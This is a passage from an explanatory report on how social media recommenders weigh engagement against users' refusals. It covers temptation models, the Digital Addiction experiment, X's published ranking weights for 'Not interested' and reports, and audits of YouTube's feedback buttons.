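| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

When value rises with p, the viewer is best off at p = 0.5, even though they watch one unwanted video per session. Removing everything that appeals to system 1 would make them worse off. But a platform that maximized session length would raise p to about 0.9, where the viewer watches between 13 and 14 videos and gains nothing.

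Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is more moreish, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen without any impulse. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. With p = 0, raising q to 0.9 and cutting v to 1.3 doubles the session from five videos to ten and lowers utility from 5 to 3. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives a similar example about chatbots that charge by use. A student may gain from a long conversation with one, but an engineer who wants a quick answer does not.

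The model can also show what a refusal might do. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a feed mixing several kinds of content behaves like a feed of one kind with the weighted average of their p, q and v. Suppose half of the betting viewer's feed is betting videos with p = 0.9 and half is cooking videos with p = 0.6, and both have v = 2 and q = 0.8. The average p is 0.75, so the viewer watches eight videos and gains a utility of 2. If they refuse betting and the platform removes it, the session shrinks to 6.5 videos and utility rises to 3.5. An engineer who judged the change by session length would wrongly think that following the refusal had made the feed worse.

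### Can people steer the feed by watching less?

A viewer who knows that the system learns from watch time could try skipping betting videos instead of pressing a button. Shirali extends the model to work out how hard this is. System 2 now decides whether to start something, system 1 decides how long to stay, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold the viewer longest.

Suppose a viewer watches betting videos for ten minutes once they start, and cooking videos for four. The algorithm will recommend betting over cooking unless the viewer skips more than 60% of the betting videos, which would bring their average watch time below four minutes. With each skip, the viewer gives up whatever enjoyment the video would have given, and the better feed comes only later. Shirali proves that skipping is worthwhile only for viewers who look far enough ahead. Other viewers end up with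 the feed that best serves the algorithm's objective. Changing the feed is even harder when many other users do want betting, because they shape what the algorithm shows by default.

A signal that takes a little effort and brings no pleasure, such as an extra click, makes it much easier for viewers to steer the algorithm. They can then show strong disinterest without skipping nearly everything that tempts them. This result is theoretical and assumes that the algorithm accounts for users' strategies and responds optimally, so it isn't evidence that existing buttons work. But it is a reason to offer a separate way to refuse, even on a platform with unlimited viewing data.

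Shirali also points out that what a user doesn't want can change between sessions. Someone may find a favorite singer too distracting at work but want to hear only that singer in the evening. Data from the evening would then be a poor guide to what they want at work the next morning.

### Separating temptation from enrichment

Kleinberg and colleagues are concerned with how long people stay. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) look at which item people choose. They give each item two scores for each user, which can vary independently. Enrichment is what the user gets out of the item, and temptation is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest value of

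w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation,

where w is the weight they give to enrichment when choosing. The options include whatever the user could do away from the platform. In the invented example below, w is 0.3.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Cooking series | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Betting video | 3 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Scrolling on another app | 2 | 7 | 5.5 |

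If the platform recommends only the documentary, the viewer leaves for the other app and gets an enrichment of 2. If it recommends only the cooking series, the viewer gets 6. If it offers the cooking series and the betting video together, the viewer picks the betting video and gets 3. The platform should therefore recommend only the cooking series, leaving out both the most tempting option, the betting video, and the most enriching one, the documentary. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows all these scores should, at every step, recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for what the user would choose instead.

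One of the three had their own experience with an untempting recommendation. They ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for almost four hours, from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. They later saw it on a 15-hour flight, where they had fewer other things to do. What a user would do off the platform can also be better than anything on it. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull, or nothing.

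In this example, a betting video harms the viewer only if they choose it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, resisting the video would also be unpleasant, so *Recommendation and Temptation* may understate the benefit of removing refused content from the feed.

The platform can't observe enrichment or temptation directly, so Anwar and colleagues propose estimating them by comparing what people choose with how they rate it. They assume that both qualities affect ratings, but that enrichment has more weight in ratings than in choices. If enrichment has a weight of 0.8 in ratings, the cooking series scores 6 and the betting video 4.2, even though the betting video scores higher when the viewer is choosing. If the platform knew both weights, it could work out the betting video's enrichment and temptation from its choice and rating scores.

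That assumption is plausible, because rating something usually takes more thought than clicking on it, but it could be wrong for someone who pressed "Not interested" in a moment of irritation. The method did better than the alternatives in simulations and on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, but that doesn't show that users of a live service would be happier. Anwar and colleagues say the method suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than Instagram or X, where seeing a recommendation and consuming it are nearly the same thing. TikTok's feed, which plays the next video as soon as the viewer swipes, seems closer to Instagram and X.

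### What people do when they can set limits

The strongest field evidence that people use social media more than they would choose to in advance comes from a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). About 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads, installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

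A randomly selected group could also set daily limits for each of these apps. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached. Nobody paid them to set limits, although the surveys encouraged them to choose ones that matched their ideal screen time. Over 12 weeks, they used the apps for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than people without the feature, and 78% kept binding limits through the final weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

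Setting a limit is much closer to pressing "Not interested" than to answering a survey, because it has consequences. The user is also deciding how to behave later, when they expect to want something different.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether using these apps is habit-forming. They paid another randomly selected group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes lower.

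Allcott and colleagues then combined the two results in an economic model. They estimated that participants would spend 48 minutes a day less on these apps, a 31% reduction, if they never used them more than they would have chosen to in advance, which is what the model means by having no self-control problems. This is more than twice the 22 minutes measured as the direct effect of the limits, because using an app less today also weakens the habit tomorrow. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. It also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, which is conservative because the true figure would be higher if they removed only some.

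A platform couldn't correct for this by counting every view as two-thirds of a view, because people differ too much. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The experiment also did not identify which posts or videos filled the unwanted time.

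People can also use an app too much and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across American social media users. They cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their American users. The limits had no statistically significant effect on overall well-being. The payments improved it slightly, mainly by making it easier for people to concentrate, but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

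According to the brief, the estimates may not describe social media today, because short videos have become far more popular since 2020. The participants were all adult volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so the feature would probably have had less effect on its own.

### Asking people about individual posts

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about individual posts. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected about twenty tweets for each. Half were the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the rest were the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets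 like it.

Participants valued the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations more than the newest ones. This is a very small advantage, even though Twitter's own experiments found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Participants valued the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the newest political tweets. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

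Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. These timelines were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, largely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from the other side. Nobody used these timelines on Twitter, so the exercise doesn't show whether people would have been happier with them.

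Agan and colleagues had found a different pattern on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect won't necessarily remove a bias, because people hold some biases even on reflection.

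In a 2026 study, Kim and colleagues had young adults arrange news feeds according to their stated preferences, then compared the results with a feed that maximized engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Some divergence was expected, because the study excluded people who had no gap between their stated preferences and their engagement.

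*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a browser extension gave some of them one of five feeds designed to reduce political hostility or add reliable news. Across the five, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Political hostility fell slightly, and so did an index of positive experiences on the platforms. The experiment shows that replacing an engagement ranking with one designed for social benefit doesn't guarantee that people will enjoy their feeds more, though it didn't directly test Milli and colleagues' idea, because none of the feeds ranked posts by what users said they wanted.

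### Why should the long-run self decide?

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the data platforms collect. It argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn what people react to rather than what they want on reflection. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that people's reflective judgments are right and their reactions wrong.

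Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's gains, and Allcott and colleagues define overuse by what people would have chosen in advance. Economists call this standard the long-run criterion. Bernheim objects that when an earlier plan conflicts with a later choice, the conflict doesn't show which one is the mistake. It could be the plan, if people overthink decisions about the future.

Bernheim's objection applies even when everyone agrees on how people behave. He imagines a family of economists who predict choices with the same formula, in which people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u is high enough. The father thinks that s measures how noticeable an option is and u measures how good it is, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. The mother thinks that s measures how good an option is and u measures how noticeable it is, so people take the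 best option they notice. Their daughter thinks that both are real preferences, which people struggle to reconcile. More data on choices won't settle the argument, because all three make the same predictions.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is open to the same dispute. In the session with p = 0.75, the viewer watched three videos after system 2 had lost interest, and each counted as a loss of 1. But system 1 kept watching because it enjoyed them. If that enjoyment is worth 1.5 per video and an analyst decides to count it, each of the three becomes a gain of 0.5, and the session is worth 6.5 instead of 2. The viewer's behavior is the same either way, and system 2 would stop opening the app at the same point because its own valuation hasn't changed.

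The limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment don't answer this objection. People who give up money for a limit clearly mean it, and their choice deserves as much attention as the hours they spend scrolling. But that choice doesn't show that they understood their situation better when they set the limit than when they reached it.

### What evidence would show that watching was a mistake?

On Bernheim's account, an analyst who calls a choice a mistake needs evidence of characterization failure and evidence that the person would otherwise have chosen differently. He gives the example of American visitors to London who look left and step into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. If they say afterwards that they weren't thinking about the consequences, and they wait for a gap whenever they look both ways, the analyst can conclude that stepping out was a mistake without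 deciding which self was in charge.

Some viewers may let one video run into the next out of habit, without considering what the next one is. A platform could test this by occasionally pausing to name the next video and asking whether to play it. If people watching betting videos usually decline, and say they hadn't been paying attention to what was coming, the platform has a good case for disregarding the views that autoplay produced. If they usually accept, the case is weak, even if they regret watching the next morning.

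Another way to identify mistaken choices is to correct people's memories. Bernheim describes a student who thinks she has passed 70% of her science tests, when she has passed 90%. She will pay $60 for a ticket that is worth $100 if she passes her next test. If she will pay $80 after a reminder of her real record, the first price reflected a mistake. Similarly, a platform could ask viewers how long they spent on betting videos last week, tell them the true figure, and see whether they choose differently.

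In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, the control group underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even after a reminder of recent use. The paper's model attributes 48 minutes a day to self-control problems, so misjudging the total can't explain most of the overuse.

Their response to habits looks more like a mistake. Participants correctly predicted that the effects of the payments would outlast the payments, so they understood that the apps are habit-forming. Those due to receive the payments learned about them three weeks ahead. Cutting down early would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn, but they cut down early by only about 12% as much as the model predicts for people who fully account for habits. They seem to have known about the habit and ignored it when deciding whether to pick up the phone. To call this a mistake in Bernheim's sense, a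 researcher would still need to show that they use their phones less when something draws their attention to the habit.

Another part of the experiment may show how quickly temptation fades. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied what happened when people reached a limit. Some could extend it immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. The researchers are still comparing these versions. They argue that a choice about using an app several minutes from now is likely to be closer to what the person prefers than a choice about using it now. If many people lose interest after two minutes, that would be good evidence that the urge is brief. It would still be unclear whether the calmer choice is the better one, which is the same question Bernheim raises about limits. Asking people what they expected to get from the extra time would help answer it.

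### Where engagement remains a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues identify conditions under which maximizing engagement does little harm even by system 2's standards. If no item is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value, people who stay longer mostly do so because they are still interested. Suppose p is never above 0.1, all values lie within 0.05 of 2, and the viewer's best possible session has five videos. The viewer can then lose at most about 0.73 units, which is less than the value of the time it takes to watch one video.

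A platform can't see p or v, but it can look for signs of them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after sessions of different lengths. Satisfaction eventually rises with session length if q is greater than p, because a long session usually means that the viewer stayed interested, and eventually falls if p is greater than q, because a long session usually means that the viewer couldn't stop. It also helps to ask people how long they had wanted to stay. Viewers who wanted five videos and watched eight would have a p of about 0.75. The platform shouldn't try to eliminate all regret about staying too long, since the best feed may contain some moreish content, as in the table, and people who never open the app have no such regret either.

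Engagement seems to work better for some subjects than for others. Twitter's algorithm did worse than the newest tweets on politics but slightly better overall, which suggests that its other choices were fairly good. There is also some evidence from outside social media. In a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, cited in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026), personalized rankings benefited people substantially more than a standard bestseller list, although some gained much more than others. Donnelly and colleagues measured the benefit as consumer surplus, which economists usually infer from choices, so the result is good evidence that personalization helps people find what they will choose, but weaker evidence that they choose well.

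The policy brief by Allcott and colleagues distinguishes features that make people want to allow themselves more time in future from features that make them want to restrict it, though both kinds increase use. Platforms could use the same distinction to decide which engagement to trust for each subject within a feed. If the betting viewer watches cooking videos to the end and never tries to limit them, the platform has little reason to doubt that they want more. It has much more reason to doubt that the twenty complete views of betting videos show the same thing, because the viewer tried to stop those videos from coming back.

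## How do ranking systems weigh refusals against predicted engagement?

A ranking system can treat a refusal as one more action to predict. For each post, it estimates the probability that the viewer will like it, reply to it or press "Not interested", then combines these estimates into a score that predicted likes and replies raise and predicted refusals lower. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for this step, so outsiders can see roughly how much predicted engagement outweighs a predicted refusal.

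In the guide to its code, X (2026) gives the formula as

final score = Σ (weight × P(action)).

P(action) is the predicted probability that this viewer will take that action on this post, and the sum covers every action the model predicts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, learns to predict these probabilities from data. To build a feed, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the viewer follows and adds posts from other accounts that seem to match the viewer's interests. It removes some of these by rule, scores the rest and picks those with the highest scores. The weights, which X can change at any time, determine how much predicted engagement it takes to offset a predicted refusal.

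### The 2023 weights

Twitter first published part of its ranking code in spring 2023. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release heavily redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the release, the main code listed the weights as zeros, and the real numbers were in a separate machine-learning repository.

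A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Negative feedback, which combined "Not interested", mutes and blocks, had a weight of −74, and a report had −369. A 5% chance of a reply therefore added

0.05 × 13.5 = 0.675

to a post's score. A 0.9% chance of negative feedback took the same amount away, as did a 0.18% chance of a report. If one in twenty viewers like this one would reply to a post, and one in 110 would reject it, the two predictions canceled out.

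In the calculator's example, a post has a 20% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 2% chance of negative feedback. The like and reply add 0.775 to its score, and the negative feedback subtracts 1.48. The total could still be positive because the model also predicted other actions, such as clicks and reposts.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* treats the large negative weight as good news because it lets users improve their feeds by spending time telling the system what they don't want. This is true only if their refusals change the model's later predictions, because the weight applies to predicted refusals, even for viewers who have never refused anything.

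### The 2026 weights

X published a new ranking system in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X promised to update the code every four weeks. The new model makes separate predictions for "Not interested", mutes, blocks and reports. The guide to the May version says that negative actions have negative weights but gives no numbers. X added the numbers on August 13, and Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release. The table compares some of them with the 2023 weights.

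| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, combined with mutes and blocks | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −74, combined as above | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74, combined as above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Refusals now count for less relative to likes than they did in 2023, but for more relative to replies. A predicted "Not interested" carries 86 times the weight of an equally likely like, down from 148 times for negative feedback in 2023. Relative to an equally likely reply, the ratio rose from 5.5 to 8.6. A 5% chance of a reply now adds 0.25 to the score, and a 0.6% chance of "Not interested" is enough to cancel it. These comparisons are rough, because the 2023 figure covered three kinds of refusal and a different model made the predictions.

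X weighs a predicted reply more heavily against a refusal when two people follow each other. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts by a mutual follow. It then takes a 2.3% chance of "Not interested" to cancel a 5% chance of a reply, about four times the chance needed for a stranger's post.

The order of the four refusals is odd. Blocking is close to a total refusal, yet a predicted block lowers a post's score less than a predicted "Not interested". The weights partly compensate for how rare each action is, but people probably block less often than they press "Not interested", so rarity should make the penalty for blocks larger. The weights are therefore not a sound measure of how strongly people object.

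The weights also change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick goes through each release with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. By Mick's count, the weight on "Not interested" grew in four steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, a 29% increase. Mick describes this as a heavier penalty, but the weight on a like rose faster, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "Not interested" fell from 86 times the weight of a predicted like to 79 times.

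### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The weights in X's ranking code multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of people who have already done so. After the August release, many people divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a comment to the code the next day explaining the mistake.

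According to the same comment, the predicted chance of a report is, on average, more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. Reports therefore subtract, on average, less than 468/1,000, or 47%, of what likes add. Without a large weight, the risk of a report would barely affect the ranking.

The formula penalizes posts that the viewer is likely to press a button on, which is different from penalizing posts the viewer doesn't want. Someone who hates betting videos but never uses the menu may have a very low predicted chance of pressing "Not interested". Most Kuaishou users in De Toni and colleagues' data never flagged a video. For people who never press the button, this part of the score would offer no protection even if the model predicted presses perfectly. Their dislike would have to affect the score in other ways, such as through a prediction that they will scroll past.

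### What an actual refusal changes

Suppose the betting viewer is on X and presses "Not interested" on a tipster's post. X had already included the penalty in the post's score before showing it, based on the model's estimate of whether the viewer would press the button, so the press itself doesn't subtract 43.2 points from any score.

X's model predicts each viewer's reactions from their recent history and a longer-lasting numerical profile, so a refusal can raise the predicted chance that the viewer will refuse similar posts later. It can also affect other people. Antipov reports that, according to the developers, a negative reaction mainly influences recommendations to people who behave similarly. The participant in Li and colleagues' study who avoided marking posts for other people's sake would therefore have had some reason to do so on X.

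X counts a refusal for ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. This is meant to stop groups from burying a post by sharing a link to it and reporting it together. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still have an effect through moderation or other systems outside the formula.

Even a refusal that affects ranking may not change the feed immediately. X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and a viewer who refreshes during that time can get posts from the same pool with their old scores. Someone who presses "Not interested" and refreshes right away could easily think the button does nothing.

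In 2023, Twitter also had a fixed rule for actual refusals. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, another guide to that code, describes a penalty on every tweet by an author the user had refused. The system multiplied the tweets' scores by 0.2 at first, by 0.6 after 70 days and by 1 after 140 days, when the penalty ended. On the day of the refusal, a tweet with a score of 3 would drop to 0.6 and still rank above one with a score of 0.5, so the guide's claim that one click removed an author for five months is an exaggeration.

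The old rule had a known size and duration, and it worked even if the model learned nothing from the refusal. But its scope was narrow, so the betting viewer would have had to refuse one tipster after another, and the penalty on each would have ended after 140 days. The guide to the May 2026 code lists no such penalty among its scoring steps, and X says it has removed most of its hand-written rules. The effect of pressing "Not interested" now seems to depend much more on what the model learns from it.

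Before scoring anything, X removes posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, along with posts that contain the viewer's muted keywords. A blocked tipster's video therefore never gets a score, no matter how likely the viewer is to watch it to the end. The weight of −31.2 applies only to accounts the viewer hasn't blocked but might.

A hard filter removes only the posts its rule describes. If the viewer mutes the word "parlay", a betting post that doesn't use the word still gets scored. The guide lists ten filters that run before scoring, and none of them responds to "Not interested". One removes posts the viewer has already seen, so the refused post shouldn't return, but similar posts can.

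Other platforms combine these mechanisms in different ways, sometimes under the same label. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* says that pressing "Not Interested" stops recommendations of posts from that author and that Instagram will try to demote similar content. One press therefore filters out the author and penalizes similar content. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, "Show less" temporarily lowers the score of a post and others like it. This is closer to Twitter's old author penalty, because a user's action lowers the score, which then recovers over time.

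### Why a large penalty is not binding

The invented example below uses X's August weights to score a betting post for someone who has refused betting once or twice.

| Prediction | Weight | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a like | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| 5% chance of a reply | 5 | +0.25 |
| 2% chance of copying the link | 20 | +0.40 |
| 30 seconds of viewing | 0.004 per second | +0.12 |
| 1% chance of "Not interested" | −43.2 | −0.43 |
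| Total | | +0.44 |

If the best cooking post scores 0.3, the betting post ranks above it, even though "Not interested" has by far the largest weight in the table. The betting post would drop below the cooking post if its predicted chance of refusal rose to about 1.3%, and its score would fall below zero at just over 2%. The ranking depends on small differences in a probability that the viewer can't see and can influence only indirectly.

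If a viewer has refused twenty betting posts in a row, a good model should predict a much higher chance than 2% that they will press the refusal button on the next one, and betting posts would rank last. But the penalty lasts only as long as the model predicts a press. If the viewer gets tired of pressing and just watches, the predicted chance of a press is likely to fall while the predicted viewing time rises. Betting posts can then return even though the viewer never withdrew the refusal. Kaplan and colleagues found this pattern on TikTok, although TikTok's system may produce it in another way.

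X keeps posts with negative total scores as candidates but ranks them below every post with a non-negative total. It squeezes the negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, which preserves their order. The system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates, so posts in this band would rarely appear, though they could if there were too few better ones.

Making the weight much larger would cause problems across the feed, because every post has some predicted chance of a refusal. If the weight were a thousand times larger, a cooking post with a 0.1% chance of "Not interested" would score 43.2 points higher than an otherwise identical one with a 0.2% chance. That difference is more than the 31.5 points a post would gain if the viewer were certain to like it, reply to it, repost it, quote it and copy its link. X would in effect be ranking the whole feed by predicted chance of refusal,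 lowest first, even for posts on subjects the viewer had never objected to. And if the model failed to recognize a betting post as betting, it might still predict a very low chance of refusal and rank the post highly.

A platform can also ignore engagement that it has reason to distrust instead of increasing the penalty. X labels posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. According to Mick, X describes the reply label as excluding predicted replies from a labeled post's ranking, but Mick could not confirm that the final switch needed to enable this is on. X applies these labels based on the author's behavior, but a platform could also ignore engagement based on a viewer's refusals. If the betting post in the example lost credit for its predicted likes, replies, link copies and viewing time, it would score −0.43 and rank below the cooking post, with no change to the weight on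 "Not interested".

### Why models learn little from refusals

This weighting depends on predicting refusals accurately, which is hard because people seldom make them. Suppose viewers press "Not interested" on one post in a thousand. A model that always predicted a zero chance of a press would be right 99.9% of the time but useless for ranking. The large weight also magnifies any error. If the model overestimates the chance of a refusal by one percentage point, the post loses 0.43 points, almost as much as it would gain from a like predicted with certainty.

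Most viewers also refuse too few posts for a model to learn much from their history alone. A viewer who sees 200 betting posts and presses "Not interested" on one might mildly dislike the topic, or might have objected only to that post. The model has to use data from similar people as well, and they may have pressed the button for different reasons.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018) described the opposite problem in *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They worried that negative feedback was so plentiful that it would outweigh the positive kind. But they studied online shopping and counted skipped products as negative feedback, and shoppers skip most of what they see. A skip is much weaker evidence of what a shopper wants than a deliberate refusal.

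The usual way of training recommenders makes the problem worse. A sequential recommender predicts what a person will engage with next from the ordered list of items they have already engaged with. Training raises the probability the model gives to the item the person actually chose. If the training data includes only positive actions, a refused video is either left out or, if the person watched it first, counted as a success.

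In 2023, a team at Google addressed this in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*. Wang, Halpern and colleagues worked on retrieval, the stage that picks candidates before detailed scoring. They kept the usual training on positive actions and added a "not-to-recommend" loss for items that people had rejected, either explicitly or through their behavior. A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. If the model gives a rejected item a probability p of being recommended, the added loss is

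−log(1 − p).

For a rejected item, the loss falls from about 0.69 at p = 0.5 to about 0.11 at p = 0.1, so the model does better by giving such items lower probabilities. Changing retrieval helps because if the system keeps fetching hundreds of betting posts, the ranking stage has to demote each one.

The Google team reported that the method worked in live experiments on a large commercial recommender. They also wanted to measure how strongly a recommender responds to a refusal, but this is hard to do with ordinary logs. People who refuse betting posts were often seeing a lot of them, so they might still see more than average even if the button worked well. The team therefore simulated different user actions and compared the recommendations that followed. The retrained system responded more strongly to negative feedback. However, the new loss only makes rejected items less likely to appear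 and doesn't guarantee that they won't.

Later researchers have also used rejected items. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) trains a music recommender on songs that listeners actually rejected, instead of the random songs engineers often use as stand-ins. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (2025) splits each person's history into a positive sequence and a negative one, and trains the model to tell the two patterns apart. The betting viewer would be an awkward case for this method, because the same twenty videos would all be positive if an engineer labeled them by watch time and all negative if the engineer labeled them by button presses.

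## Do "not interested" and block controls work?

X's code shows how much a predicted refusal counts in the ranking, but not how a person's feed changes after they press the button. Researchers have tested this on YouTube and TikTok by pressing the buttons, or having volunteers press them, and recording what the platform recommended next. Two studies of YouTube reached nearly opposite conclusions about "Not interested". A study of TikTok used accounts that behaved like the betting viewer, watching each video before refusing it.

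### Volunteers with a "Stop Recommending" button

Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, ran a randomized experiment with YouTube users from December 2021 to June 2022. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports the results. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which sets out the methods, the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals in four randomly assigned groups: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a removal from the watch history. In a control group, it sent nothing. Another group never saw the button, which let Mozilla measure how often people gave feedback without it.

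The control group matters because videos resembling a rejected one became rarer over the following weeks even when YouTube received no refusal. Mozilla suggests that popular subjects change, or that YouTube gradually lowers its estimate of an interest the person hasn't shown recently. In a before-and-after comparison, part of this decline would have looked like an effect of the buttons.

The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards, and counted a pair as a "bad recommendation" if the two were too similar. In one pair, the rejected video was about the scariest twist endings in horror films, and the later one, from the same channel, was about the scariest opening scenes. Research assistants judged 44,434 of the roughly 163 million pairs, and a model trained on their judgments estimated the similarity of the rest. According to Mozilla's *Meager and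 inadequate*, the chapter with the main results, about 2.3% of the control group's pairs were bad.

Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing videos from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Mozilla calculated these percentages from "high-risk" pairs judged by research assistants, so they are better for comparing the buttons than for estimating how many unwanted videos a typical user sees. If the same proportion held for all recommendations, "Not interested" would lower the rate of bad recommendations from 2.3% to about 2%.

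Only 6,147 of the study's 22,722 participants rejected any videos. They rejected 30,314 in total, or about five each over nearly seven months. On average, there were more than 5,000 later recommendations to compare with each rejected video. The experiment therefore measured how occasional rejections affect a very large number of later recommendations.

Many of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that the buttons changed nothing, or changed things only briefly. "Eventually it always comes back," one wrote. In one case Mozilla published, a participant removed a video from their watch history. It was a medical video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended it again, along with dozens of videos with nearly identical titles. Removing a video from the history may be an odd way to refuse it, because this also deletes the record that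 the person has already seen it.

Tubefilter (2022) points out that the volunteers chose to install the extension, RegretsReporter, and so may not be typical, and that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the volunteers probably care more than most people about bad recommendations.

### What had YouTube promised?

YouTube objected to the study's measure of its controls. In Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, spokesperson Elena Hernandez said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. Mezha.Media, citing The Verge, reports YouTube's explanation that "Not interested" removes one video and "Don't recommend channel" stops recommendations of one channel.

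If the buttons aren't meant to block whole topics or viewpoints, many of the recommendations Mozilla counted as bad were consistent with what YouTube promised. A person who rejected one Fox News clip and then saw another had refused only the first clip, not the network. Mozilla concedes that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic forever, and that people's later viewing may have justified some of the recommendations. It still expects the buttons to prevent unwanted recommendations, since YouTube offers no other tools for this. The buttons could work as YouTube designed them and still leave users with no way to refuse a topic. The worry about echo chambers also applies more readily to a political viewpoint than to sports betting.

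One of Mozilla's results doesn't require judging whether videos are similar. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" lowered this to about 0.1%, and the pattern was the same within a week of pressing the button. According to 9to5Google, YouTube told users when it introduced the button that they should no longer see suggestions from that channel, though they might still find its videos by subscribing or searching. Some participants may have subscribed or searched, giving YouTube a reason to recommend the channel again. Mozilla couldn't rule this out but thinks it unlikely to explain every case. The button therefore removed about three-quarters of the recommendations it should have removed, which is much better than 43% but less than a hard filter would remove.

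### Forty presses on one topic

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used software instead of volunteers. Their study is a sock-puppet audit, a test that uses scripted accounts controlled by researchers. In August 2022, they ran 139 YouTube accounts, each with one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (active criticism of religion by atheists), the American political left and the American political right.

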